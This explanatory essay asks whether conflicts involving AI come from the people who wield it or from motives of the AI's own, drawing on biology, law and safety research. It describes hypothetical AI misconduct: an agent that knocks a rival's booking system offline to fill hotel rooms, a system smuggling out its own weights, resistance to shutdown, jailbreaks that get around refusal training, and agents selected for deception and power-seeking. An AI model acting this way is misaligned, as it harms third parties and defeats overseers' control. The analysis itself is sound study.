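# Whether conflicts involving AI are driven by the people who use it or by the AI's own motives

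## The claim, the argument for it, and how to tell whose conflict it is

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would cause serious conflicts involving artificial intelligence (AI). Many expect people to cause them, with a government, a criminal group or a single person using an AI system as a weapon against others, as people have used earlier machines. Others think an AI system could itself cause a conflict because it had come to pursue or protect something that nobody asked it to. If only people can cause these conflicts, the things to watch are who gets access to capable systems and what armies do with them. If AI systems can cause them too, what training leads those systems to pursue or protect also matters, even when everyone who uses them means well.

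### The systems, and the words for what goes wrong

A language model is a program that produces text, code or commands to other software by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Developers build it using deep learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as learning from examples. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, and when the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. After enough adjustments, the weights hold patterns that no engineer deliberately put there and that researchers still understand poorly.

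An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or other software. It works with limited human oversight, which is most of its appeal. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, describes how an agent plans, gathers information, tries repeatedly and adjusts when it meets an obstacle. An agent's assigned goal is the task or aim that a developer or user gives it.

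Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The system tries something and receives a score, and the training procedure shifts the system's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) formally describes this training as a search for the way of behaving that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, usually discounted. The discounted sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. People can supply the rewards directly by judging the behaviour, but more often a second program, the reward function, supplies them. Developers either write this function by hand or train it to predict how a person would rate what the system did.

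Developers use reward to shape a model's conduct and to make it competent at long tasks. To shape conduct, they give a negative reward when, for example, the model produces an offensive message. According to *How to Count AIs*, the model generalises some set of high-level values from many such examples. To build competence, developers set problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs or code that must pass tests, and reward only the correct ones. The model learns from this to backtrack from dead ends, try alternatives and persist. So an agent already has a trained habit of getting past obstacles before any user gives it instructions.

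The training procedure uses reward as a signal, but the finished system may not pursue reward or what its developers intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward measures the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it in new circumstances.

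Safety researchers mainly divide the dangers into misuse and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. Misalignment is the system itself knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The two differ in which actor is the adversary. A third category, mistakes, covers cases where the system does not know that its output will cause harm, such as an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it was unaware the line needed maintenance. The fourth, structural risks, covers harm that arises among many parties with no single one at fault.

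Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. The term covers an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, so a system can be misaligned in their sense without plotting anything.

The terms misuse and misalignment don't quite match the two views about where conflict comes from. Under the DeepMind definition, an army that builds its own autonomous weapon and fires it at an enemy is not misusing it, because the developer intended the harm. (*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word more widely and counts nation states and autonomous weapons under misuse.) A better word for the human side is therefore "wielder", meaning a person, group or state that directs an AI system against others, with or without the developer's approval. Misalignment is too broad a term for the machine's side, since it may well cover a system that harms someone once because harm was the shortest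 way to finish a job. An AI has a motive of its own if its behaviour across situations shows a lasting disposition to pursue or protect something that nobody assigned, whether or not it is conscious.

### The wielder thesis and its premises

The wielder thesis is the claim that serious conflicts involving AI will be between humans, with AI as the instrument. A well-known statement of it is the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They expect that AI "almost certainly will" become a weapon, and in their worst case armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war. Even then, they write, "the robots will remain under our command", and humans will have only themselves to blame. The philosopher Michael Huemer has defended a version of this view.

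Command and blame are separate, though the article's closing sentence combines them. A farmer who leaves a gate open is to blame for what the bull does next, but he doesn't command the bull. The wielder thesis depends on the claim about command. Blame is much easier to establish, because people build and deploy AI systems and one can nearly always find someone who should have been more careful.

Zador and LeCun argue informally, and mostly from evolution, that AI has no survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. The full argument needs five premises.

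1. To be a party to a conflict on its own account, a system needs motives of its own.
2. In animals, hostile and defensive motives come from evolved survival dispositions.
3. AI did not evolve, so it does not inherit those dispositions.
4. Nothing else supplies AI with such motives or with an equivalent.
5. Humans have such motives and will use AI to act on them.

Premise 1 is largely a point about what it means to be a party to a conflict. A rifle, for example, is used in a war but has no side in it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic harm requires neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine, since a poorly specified objective or an unexpected generalisation could be enough. That is compatible with premise 1, but it means that the wielder thesis, even if true, concerns only who the parties to a conflict are and leaves open how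 dangerous AI systems are to people who have no enemies.

Premise 5 has the most direct support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminal groups and state-associated attackers are already using general-purpose AI in their operations. But the premise establishes only that some conflicts involving AI will be driven by the people who use it. To support the wielder thesis, the rest of the argument has to rule out the AI's own motives as a source of conflict.

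The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The two premises about evolution rule out only inheritance. A man who inherited no money is not necessarily poor, because he may have earned or won some. Similarly, a system that inherited no survival dispositions may have acquired something like them from another source, and premise 4 has to rule out every such source. Defending it requires examining each possibility, since a single real counterexample would refute it.

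An AI system could acquire a motive to protect itself in several ways. An assigned goal can lead to instrumental self-preservation, in which the system avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching the goal. A language model might also learn the motive from human writing, which is full of people who fear for their lives and hit back. Training might reward self-protective behaviour by accident, or a developer might build it in on purpose. Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence itself is not a source, because it provides the means to a goal and never the goal. Even if they are right, a trained agent also has a history of rewards, a stock of human text and a task, and their argument does not rule out any of these as a source.

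Premise 4 also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, nothing supplies hostile or defensive motives by default, that is, through ordinary training and use, without anyone aiming to produce or prevent them. On the strong reading, nothing could supply them at all. Hardly anyone needs the strong reading, and it looks false, since a developer could presumably train a system to resist shutdown. Because the premise includes the words "or an equivalent", any behaviour that works like a hostile or defensive motive would count against it, whatever underlies that behaviour. A survival drive, for example, would be a disposition to avoid shutdown or destruction for its own sake, even when no other goal requires it. An observer could look for that disposition without first deciding whether the machine feels anything.

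### Three questions to ask of any conflict

Someone who is looking at an actual incident needs a more practical tool than five premises. Three questions do most of the work:

- Who set the aim?
- Who chose the hostile means?
- Who could have stopped it?

To choose a harmful course here means only to settle on it from the courses available, which a machine can do without any inner deliberation. In a pure wielder case, the answer to all three questions is a human being. In an unordered attack, meaning a hostile act by an AI agent that no person directed or asked for, the question about means has a different answer, whatever one says about the other two. Some familiar cases without computers show how the three answers can differ.

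If a man pays a stranger to shoot a business rival, the conflict belongs to the client. The client set the aim and, by ordering the death itself, also chose the hostile means, though the killer picked the place and the gun. Either of them could have stopped it. The killer took the work for money and has no quarrel with the victim. Criminal law reaches a similar result indirectly. In the common-law tradition, a free and informed act by a second adult normally breaks the causal link between the first person and the harm. That would clear the client, but he is still guilty of the killer's crime as an accomplice. Both people can be fully responsible for the same death, and one's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

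This is the closest human model for the wielder thesis, but it fits awkwardly because the killer could have refused. Unlike a rifle, an AI agent may also be able to refuse. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) extrapolates from chat models and predicts that the same training will make agents resist plans that conflict with it, so they will often refuse malicious users. The user can then try to "jailbreak" the agent by finding inputs that get around its training. In such a case, those who could have stopped the harm include the agent, or more exactly the developer who trained it to refuse.

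That brake has drawbacks wherever developers put it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that the techniques that make a very capable system reliably follow human instructions also make misuse possible. A system with little agency raises less concern about misalignment but more about misuse, because it lacks one potential obstacle to a malicious user. A developer who worries about rebellious machines and makes a product more obedient therefore makes it a better weapon for its next user, unless it also robustly resists bad orders.

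The answers are different for a guard dog that bites the postman when its owner keeps it only to scare off burglars. The dog chose to bite on the spot, out of dispositions that its owner did not create, though he may have sharpened them. The owner could have prevented the bite with a chain, but the motives behind it were the dog's own. Having an owner therefore does not settle whose conflict it is. The premise that AI did not evolve is meant to rule out such motives in AI systems. If AI systems turned out to resemble the dog, by whatever process, the wielder thesis would be hard to defend even if every system had an owner.

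International lawyers have spent decades on a harder case, the proxy militia. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists, says that a group's conduct counts as an act of a state if the group carries it out on that state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading dispute concerned the contras, rebels whom the United States backed against the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own planning, direction and support. It attributed the contras' acts to the United States only in certain instances where the United States had taken part and given directions. General dependence and support were not enough. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal later applied a less strict test in the case of Duško Tadić. It required "overall control", which goes beyond paying for and equipping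 a force and includes helping to plan and supervise its operations. The International Law Commission observed that the tribunal was deciding a different question, namely which rules of humanitarian law applied, and concluded that the degree of control should be judged case by case.

The militia members' aims only partly overlap with their sponsor's, so the conflict can belong to both. The law also distinguishes militias from soldiers in a way that applies fairly well to AI. A state is responsible for what its own soldiers do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, but it is responsible for what a militia does only if it directed or controlled the conduct. Two lawyers who agree on every fact about an incident involving an AI agent could therefore disagree about whose act it was, if one thinks of the agent as a soldier and attributes its unordered acts to whoever deployed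 it, while the other thinks of it as a militia and first asks who directed the particular operation.

The last case starts without a quarrel. Suppose a hotel owner asks an AI agent to fill more rooms in August. The agent finds that a rival across the street takes most of the bookings, finds a weakness in the rival's reservation system, and takes the system down for a week. The owner bore the rival no ill will and gave a harmless order, but the agent chose a hostile way to carry it out. The owner could have stopped the agent if he had been watching, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that agents' autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does damage. The developer could have stopped it earlier, by training the agent differently or limiting what it could reach.

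Such gaps between what a user orders and how the agent carries it out are a normal part of delegation. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a user who sends an agent to buy groceries, including eggs. The user has implied that the agent should get them at the best cost, but when bird flu pushes up the price of eggs, it is no longer obvious what the user would want. *How to Count AIs* makes the same point about an agent asked to plan a poetry reading or design an app, whose goals and behaviours "are not a copy of the user's goals or plans". Usually the gap is harmless and the user never notices it.

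Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary, treats this as the main danger and calls it obedience. Its model is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which on this reading killed the crew by following the logic of its mission. In the commentary's example, an agent told to maximise a company's profits might decide that getting rid of regulatory oversight serves that goal. The evidence is thin. The profit-maximising agent is hypothetical, and the actual cases, a market crash set off by high-frequency trading and a video recommender that promoted misinformation, involve narrow programs that optimised a quantity. These cases show that an assigned goal can do damage, but they show little about the choice of hostile means. "Obedience" is also only partly accurate, because the system pursued the aim it was given by means nobody had ordered.

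Zador and LeCun also mention HAL, but they read the story the other way, as a computer turning on its crew to preserve itself. Two careful readings of the same film differ on the motive, even though every relevant event is on screen. A single episode often can't settle which motive was at work. The test would be to remove the mission, threaten shutdown again, and see whether the machine still resists. If it stops resisting, the self-preservation was instrumental, but if it still resists with no goal left to serve, that looks like a survival drive, and so like a motive of the machine's own.

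The hotel case is therefore mixed. It counts against the claim that the machines remain under human command, since nobody commanded the attack. It does not refute premise 4, because the agent may have had no lasting disposition and would have done something harmless if that had filled the rooms. Cases can also be mixed in the other direction. Shah and colleagues, who stress that their headings are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of its own weights. Grey and Segerie report that in an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many fitted no single category.

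### Why there may be no human share to measure

The question people tend to ask about mixed cases, how much of the harm is due to humans and how much to machines, often has no answer. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an AI agent has two kinds of user, benign and hostile, and comes in two versions. The restrained version stays within its task, and the overreaching one takes harmful steps that nobody asked for. The table gives an invented number of harms per 1,000 uses for each combination of user and version.

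| | Restrained AI | Overreaching AI |
|---|---|---|
| Benign user | 1 | 11 |
| Hostile user | 41 | 201 |

In the worst cell, hostile users have the overreaching version and 201 harms occur. Replacing the hostile users with benign ones leaves 11 harms and prevents 190, or about 95%. Repairing the overreach instead, with the users still hostile, leaves 41 and prevents 160, or about 80%. By this reckoning, humans account for about 95% of the harm and the machine for about 80%, and the unrounded shares add up to 174%.

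The sums are correct. On the simplest reading, 1 of the 201 harms would have happened anyway, 40 require only a hostile user, 10 require only an overreaching machine, and the other 150 require both. Removing either factor prevents those 150, so both calculations count them. The number of harms attributed to hostile users also depends on which factor is removed first. Removing hostile users first prevents 190 harms, and repairing the machine afterwards prevents another 10. Repairing the machine first prevents 160, and removing hostile users afterwards prevents another 40.

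Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, made the general point about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argued that it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to the causes of an individual event when those causes interact, and that one can do so only when they are fully independent. If the worst cell in the invented table held 51 harms instead of 201, the two causes would be independent, like the two bricklayers, and the hostile user would account for 40 harms and the overreach for 10, whichever one removed first.

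Medicine has a real case with the same structure. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 study of insulation workers in the United States, with 276 deaths from lung cancer. Compared with non-smokers who had no exposure to asbestos, smoking raised the risk about 10-fold, asbestos about 5-fold, and both together about 50-fold. If the risk of a smoker who worked with asbestos is set at 53, 1 part is the base risk, 10 come from smoking, 4 from asbestos and 38 from the interaction. Because the interaction counts toward both causes, smoking accounts for about 90% of the risk and asbestos for about 80%. The interaction is not this strong in every group of workers, and researchers have applied an additive model, which has no interaction, to one cohort in Quebec. The size of the interaction has to be estimated from data, as it would for hostile users and overreaching machines.

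Epidemiologists call the quantity in these calculations the attributable fraction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) defines it as (P(D) − P(D | Ē)) / P(D), where P(D) is the overall probability of disease and P(D | Ē) is the probability among people without the exposure. In the example, (201 − 11) / 201 gives the 95%. Levine notes that fractions calculated for one factor at a time will usually add up to more than 100%, because a single case may need several causes together, and removing any one of them would have prevented it.

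Statisticians can make the shares add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by giving weights to classes of joint causes instead of to single causes. A similar approach divides the invented harms into roughly 20% from hostile users alone, 5% from overreach alone, 75% from the two in combination, and a trace of background. The largest share belongs to neither side, so this division doesn't show whether the humans or the machines were mainly at fault. Splitting the 150 joint harms equally would attribute 115 of the 201 harms to humans, but that split would be a convention, since there is no factual reason to prefer halves to thirds.

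Levine also warns that an attributable fraction grows as the definition of the exposure gets broader. If being older than 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, one could report a fraction of 100% and learn nothing about the disease. "Human involvement" can be broadened in the same way. If it includes everyone who built, trained, sold or switched on the system, humans account for all the harm AI will ever do, even harm from a machine with a fully developed survival drive. If defenders of the wielder thesis answer every attack that nobody ordered by saying that somebody made the agent, they have made the definition so broad that no incident could count against the thesis.

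Levine recommends asking which interventions are available and what they would change, rather than assigning shares. That question can have a definite answer even when there is no definite share. For example, a developer may be unable to tell hostile users from benign ones but able to retrain the agent to stay within its task. In the worst cell, this retraining prevents 160 harms in every 1,000 uses and leaves 41 for others to deal with.

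## What fight-or-flight is in animals, and what a counterpart in AI would need

The argument from evolution traces hostile and defensive motives to survival dispositions, the best known of which is the fight-or-flight response. In this response, an animal detects a threat, its body prepares for exertion, and it then freezes, escapes or attacks, depending largely on how near the threat is.

### What happens in the body

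In *Bodily changes in pain, hunger, fear, and rage* (1915), the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon traced much of the bodily side of fight-or-flight to the adrenal glands, which release a hormone he called adrenin (adrenaline) when an animal is in pain, afraid or enraged. The liver then releases stored sugar, which the muscles burn. Blood moves from the gut to the heart, lungs, brain and limbs, and the airways widen. A small dose of the hormone restored tired muscle to its normal responsiveness in three to five minutes, while rest alone took between fifteen minutes and two hours. Blood also clots faster, which limits the loss from a wound. In one experiment, blood from a highly excited cat clotted in a minute or less, but took three and a half minutes after Cannon cut the nerves that control the adrenal glands.

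Most of these changes begin before the exertion they prepare for. Fast, deep breathing, for example, clears carbon dioxide from the blood before the muscles produce more. The changes are involuntary reflexes, and they suit running and fighting equally well. Cannon adopted the psychologist William McDougall's idea that fear goes with flight and anger with attack, and he argued that extra sugar would help in "flight or conflict". He measured the changes but inferred their purpose, mainly from the general usefulness of reflexes, and he warned readers to keep facts and inferences apart. He also noted that terror can paralyse an animal until it has something definite to do.

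### How distance changes the response

The animal's next response depends on the threat. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* (Smith, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the predatory imminence continuum, a theory that matches each kind of defence to how close the animal is to contact with the threat. Closeness here includes time and probability as well as space.

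A rat is more watchful outside its nest, even when no predator is in sight. In some experiments, rats lived for long periods with a safe nest and a separate feeding area where they occasionally received a shock. They made fewer trips and ate larger meals, which kept their weight up. When the shocks became more likely, the rats ate less and lost weight.

Once a rat detects a predator, it usually freezes, because movement attracts attention and can trigger an attack. Freezing differs physically from the state Cannon studied. *Freeze for action*, a review of research on animals and humans, describes it as a still, attentive state in which the heart slows, and places fight-or-flight later, when attack is imminent. At the point of contact, the rat jumps, screams and struggles. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) calls fighting a last resort for when other strategies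 have failed or escape is impossible. It cites work in which rats in a box far from a cat froze, or fled if they had a way out, while those in a box near the cat panicked and fled or fought.

People show a similar shift. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reviews experiments in which a virtual predator chased volunteers through a computer maze, and they received real shocks if it caught them. As the predator closed in, activity fell in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, and rose in a midbrain region associated with panic. The volunteers also made more movement errors, which got them caught.

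### Defence without felt fear

The word "fear" can mean a feeling or the machinery that makes an animal freeze or run. LeDoux (2022) argues in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that the two are separate. Defensive survival circuits, which in mammals run through a brain region called the amygdala, detect threats and start the behaviour and bodily changes. The conscious feeling, on his account, comes from different processing in the cortex. Part of his evidence is that threatening images flashed too briefly for people to notice still activate the amygdala and produce bodily reactions, though the viewers report no fear. Patients with a damaged amygdala can also still have emotional experiences in some conditions.

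Other researchers think the deep brain structures also produce the feeling, and LeDoux describes parts of his own cortical model as hypothetical. The dispute matters less for defence itself. Bacteria move away from harmful molecules without a nervous system, and hardly anyone thinks they do so out of fear. So if a machine defended itself, that would not show that it felt anything.

### Why selection favours conditional aggression

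An animal that attacked everything it met would often get hurt for little gain. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulation to explain why fights within a species usually stop short of serious injury. Biologists had often explained this restraint as good for the species, but Maynard Smith and Price showed that it also benefits the individual.

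The simplest version is the hawk-dove game. Two animals of the same species compete for a resource that adds 40 units to the winner's reproductive success, while a serious injury subtracts 100. A hawk escalates until it wins or is hurt. A dove displays but retreats if its opponent escalates. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 100, so the average result for each is (40 − 100) / 2 = −30. When two doves meet, each gains 20 on average.

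| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −30 | 40 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 20 |

If p is the share of hawks in the population, a hawk earns −30p + 40(1 − p) on average and a dove earns 20(1 − p). Both earn 12 when p is 0.4. If hawks rise to 50%, they earn 5 and doves earn 10, so hawks decline. If hawks fall to 30%, they earn 19 and doves earn 14, so hawks spread. The population therefore settles at 40% hawks.

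When the harm from injury is greater than the value of the prize, the stable share of hawks is the value divided by the harm. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* uses a value of 2 and a harm of 10, which gives 20%. If the prize is worth more than the harm, the whole population becomes hawks. The stable mix can also be worse for the group than having no hawks. In an example with larger payoffs, each animal would earn 20 in a population of doves, compared with 12 in the stable mix, but a single hawk among the doves would earn 40 and its descendants would spread.

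A population with 40% hawks could consist of animals that always fight and animals that never do. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no mutant strategy can outdo once the whole population has adopted it. They conclude that a mixed strategy is likely when the contestants are alike, but contestants usually differ, for example in size or in which arrived first.

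Suppose an animal fights like a hawk if it was there first and yields like a dove if it came second, and that the two roles are equally common. Two animals with this rule never fight, and they average 20. A hawk that enters their population meets an owner half the time and a newcomer half the time, so it averages (−30 + 40) / 2 = 5. A dove averages (0 + 20) / 2 = 10. Neither can spread, so conditional aggression is stable even though every animal acts in its own interest. Size can settle a contest in the same way. When funnel-web spiders compete for a web, they first vibrate it, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can make it win.

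The hawk-dove game covers rivals of one species. For prey facing a predator, the counterpart is escape theory, which holds that an animal flees when the risk of staying outweighs what it would lose by leaving, such as food, a mate or the energy spent fleeing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feeding animal would lose 3 units by leaving and 100 by dying. It should stay while staying adds a 1% risk of death, because the expected loss is only 1 unit, and flee once the added risk passes 3%. If leaving would instead lose it 6 units, it should let the predator come closer before fleeing. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* cites evidence of this flexibility in mice, which freeze more when they have no refuge and quickly learn that an expanding shadow overhead is harmless.

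An animal with a strong fight-or-flight disposition is therefore peaceful most of the time. An AI system with a counterpart to this disposition probably would be too, so a system's good behaviour in ordinary use, when nothing threatens it, would be weak evidence that it lacked the disposition.

### Five marks of a counterpart

A fight-or-flight disposition is a standing readiness to detect threats to oneself and to answer them by attack or escape, whatever else one is doing. An AI system has no adrenal glands, so a counterpart would have to match what the animal response does. The biology suggests five marks:

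- The system has something of its own at stake, which it protects even when no assigned goal depends on it.
- It detects threats to that thing and distinguishes them from harmless events.
- It responds by attack or escape. Hiding counts as escape, since freezing helps an animal to avoid detection.
- The response takes priority over the current task.
- The response persists when the wording or the setting changes.

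Attack and escape are visible in behaviour, and so is the priority they take over other activities. *The risks of unconcern* quotes a definition of survival circuits according to which, under threat, "specific kinds of responses rise in priority, other activities are inhibited". The rats that lost weight fit this description. To look for the same shift in priorities in an AI agent, a researcher could threaten it when defending itself would mean failing its task.

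Persistence also shows in behaviour, but only over many trials. Hoffman, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiety, fear, panic*, gave some mice ten shocks in one chamber. Two days later all the mice received a single shock in a different chamber. When they returned to that chamber the next day, the mice that had received the ten earlier shocks froze more than the others. The experiment used only 16 mice, but it shows a lasting disposition rather than a reaction to one place. To look for such a disposition in a language model, a researcher would rephrase the threat, change the task and tools, and remove anything that resembled a familiar story about rebellious machines. If the response disappeared after these changes, it would be due more to the prompt than to the system.

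Detection is harder to judge from outside. A researcher can change only the target of a threat, for instance by telling the agent that someone will shut down an unrelated program, and see whether the agent behaves differently. But an agent that does nothing may have missed the threat or registered it without reacting. Stillness is ambiguous in mice too. The software that Hoffman and colleagues used recorded some freezing in mice that had received no shocks, which they attributed to sleep or other inactivity.

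It is hardest to establish whether the system has something of its own at stake. A system that still defends itself after losing its assigned goal, as in the test suggested for HAL, may have a survival drive, or it may be reproducing a pattern from its training text that fits the scene. Evidence from inside the system could help distinguish these explanations. Smith and colleagues report that inhibiting the amygdala dramatically reduces freezing in rodents. The equivalent test in AI would be to find internal activity that appears across many different threats to the system, suppress it, and see whether the system stops defending itself but can still do ordinary work. Asking the system whether it is afraid would help much less. LeDoux treats verbal report as the best evidence of consciousness in humans, partly because all human brains share the same basic structure. A language model does not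 share that structure, so its reports of fear lack this support.

### Testing the marks on four simple cases

Four familiar cases show what each mark contributes.

| | Own stake | Detects threats to it | Attack or escape | Priority | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No |
| Program that saves work before a power cut | No | Only to the user's work | No | Yes | No |
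| Missile that evades interceptors | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only against expected threats |
| Bee that dies stinging | Yes, the colony | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system can keep a quantity steady without being able to defend itself. A thermostat corrects changes in temperature, but if the house caught fire, it would only switch off the heating, which would not protect it.

When the program that saves work receives a signal from a backup battery, it stops its current task, writes the open document to disk and lets the computer shut down. It gives the emergency priority, but it protects the user's document and doesn't try to keep itself running. Engineers can easily make a program interrupt its task, so priority without the other marks is weak evidence of a counterpart to fight-or-flight.

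The missile is the most misleading case if one looks only at behaviour. It detects an interceptor and swerves, much as a hare swerves from a dog, but it evades destruction only so that it can reach its target, where it destroys itself. Its designers assigned the target and programmed it to evade the threats they expected. This is instrumental self-preservation on a wielder's behalf, which is consistent with the wielder thesis.

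A definition based on self-preservation would exclude the honeybee, even though she clearly defends her nest. A worker will leave her other work to attack a large animal that disturbs it. Her barbed sting catches in a mammal's skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. Selection could favour this sacrifice because workers rarely reproduce and their genes pass on mainly through relatives in the colony. "Something of its own" therefore has to include anything that the creature is disposed to protect and that nobody assigned to it, not only its own survival.

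On that reading, the bee has a motive of its own without a survival drive. An AI system could likewise be indifferent to its own shutdown but ready to defend another system or a goal it had picked up in training. So even if Zador and LeCun are right that AI has no survival instinct, that would not establish premise 4, because a motive to protect something else would also count against it.

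## Whether systems that did not evolve lack survival drives

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argue that natural selection gave animals their survival instinct, and that AI did not go through this process, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. As evidence, they cite Asian elephants, whose females live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males, presumably about as intelligent, often fight over mates. Orangutans are also very intelligent, yet the females don't seek dominance. They infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

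Comparing animals helps show that intelligence doesn't require a drive for dominance, but it can't show the same for survival, because every intelligent animal has survival instincts. A female elephant that never fights for rank still runs from a fire. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a more useful example in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Engineers have improved chess programs for decades, and the ones that now beat every grandmaster are no harder to control than the early ones. Skill can therefore grow without a survival drive, at least in a program that has no information about itself or its operators. Chess programs are weaker evidence about an agent that can read an email about its own replacement.

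### Domestication and the two meanings of "goal"

One objection to the claim that AI did not go through selection is that developers make many versions of a model, keep the ones that perform well and build later models on them, which looks rather like selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept this and give a stronger version of the argument, which depends mainly on who does the selecting.

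The argument starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Dogs meet these conditions as fully as wolves do. But breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so in many breeds meekness and obedience helped dogs leave offspring.

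Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems easily meet it, since people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient, helpful systems, and a developer has good reason to retrain a model that resists its users.

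Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select them for lethality as deliberately as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting, and Boudry and Friederich count such systems as domesticated. Because the danger comes from what the army wanted, the case seems to fit the wielder thesis, but only while the army controls the aggression. A breeder who selects for aggression cannot control every occasion on which a dog acts on it, and Boudry and Friederich note that dogs from aggressive breeds sometimes endanger their owners.

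Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* distinguishes two senses of "goal". An animal's goals are drives that it can't give up and that hold in every context, and they come with a sense of self and an impulse to preserve that self. A program's goal is a narrow target in a particular context, such as winning the current game of chess. Boudry thinks most scenarios of AI domination start with a program's goal and then assume, without argument, that it has the properties of an animal's. He writes that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody gives it any input.

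The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover most of a language model's dispositions, which came from training rather than from evolution or explicit programming. Only testing can show whether a given disposition is narrow or persists when the context changes. A model's inactivity when idle is also weak evidence that it lacks a survival drive, because a model can have a disposition without acting on it at the time.

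Boudry's best support comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive. A gazelle that ignores lions tends to leave fewer offspring, however good it is at finding grass, so selection has favored staying alive in every generation. When a model answers badly in training, the procedure adjusts its weights, and the model gains nothing by avoiding the adjustment. A model that ignores threats to itself loses no reward unless its tasks include such threats. Drexler adds that an AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop. Such a product has no lasting, unified entity for a survival drive to protect.

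### Whether a system with nothing to lose can care

The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further than the argument from selection, holding that only a system that maintains itself, and could fail to, can care whether it exists. Heylighen (2026) draws on this work in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* to argue that language models have no drives of their own.

A living body constantly rebuilds its proteins, membranes and tissues from the food and energy it takes in, and dies if it stops. Di Paolo and others call this condition precarious, and it makes some events good for the organism and others bad. A river, by contrast, does nothing to refill itself in a drought. Evolution has also given animals internal responses that stand in for selection. An animal spits out a bitter berry because ancestors that swallowed poisonous ones tended to die, so the taste now deters it from eating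 something that might kill it.

A language model produces text for people and does not rebuild itself. According to Heylighen, its goals come from its users' prompts. Its weights can sit on a disk for years without wearing out or needing anything. Heylighen concludes that such a system has no motivation to preserve itself, dominate or compete for resources.

The wielder thesis depends on how AI systems behave, whether or not Di Paolo is right about caring. A missile can evade interceptors without caring about anything, and an AI system could likewise have a lasting disposition to avoid deletion. Engineers might also make a system precarious, for example by building an agent that had to earn money to rent its servers and stopped running when the money ran out. Di Paolo might well deny that this agent maintains itself, since it would not rebuild its own chips, but its continued operation would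 depend on what it did.

Heylighen also weakens his own conclusion by holding that language models implicitly absorb human values from their training text. If a system can acquire values that way without being alive, it is unclear why it could not acquire a concern with survival too.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI anyway. There are many AI systems, they differ, new ones copy or imitate successful ones, and some spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between states to drive this selection. He argues that a firm that lets its agents make more decisions on their own will beat more cautious rivals, which will then have to do the same. He thinks the agents that win will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking,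 with weak moral constraints.

Self-preservation could spread without anyone wanting it. If one AI product is easy to switch off and another is so built into a company's daily work that switching it off would be expensive, the second will tend to stay in use, and later products will resemble it.

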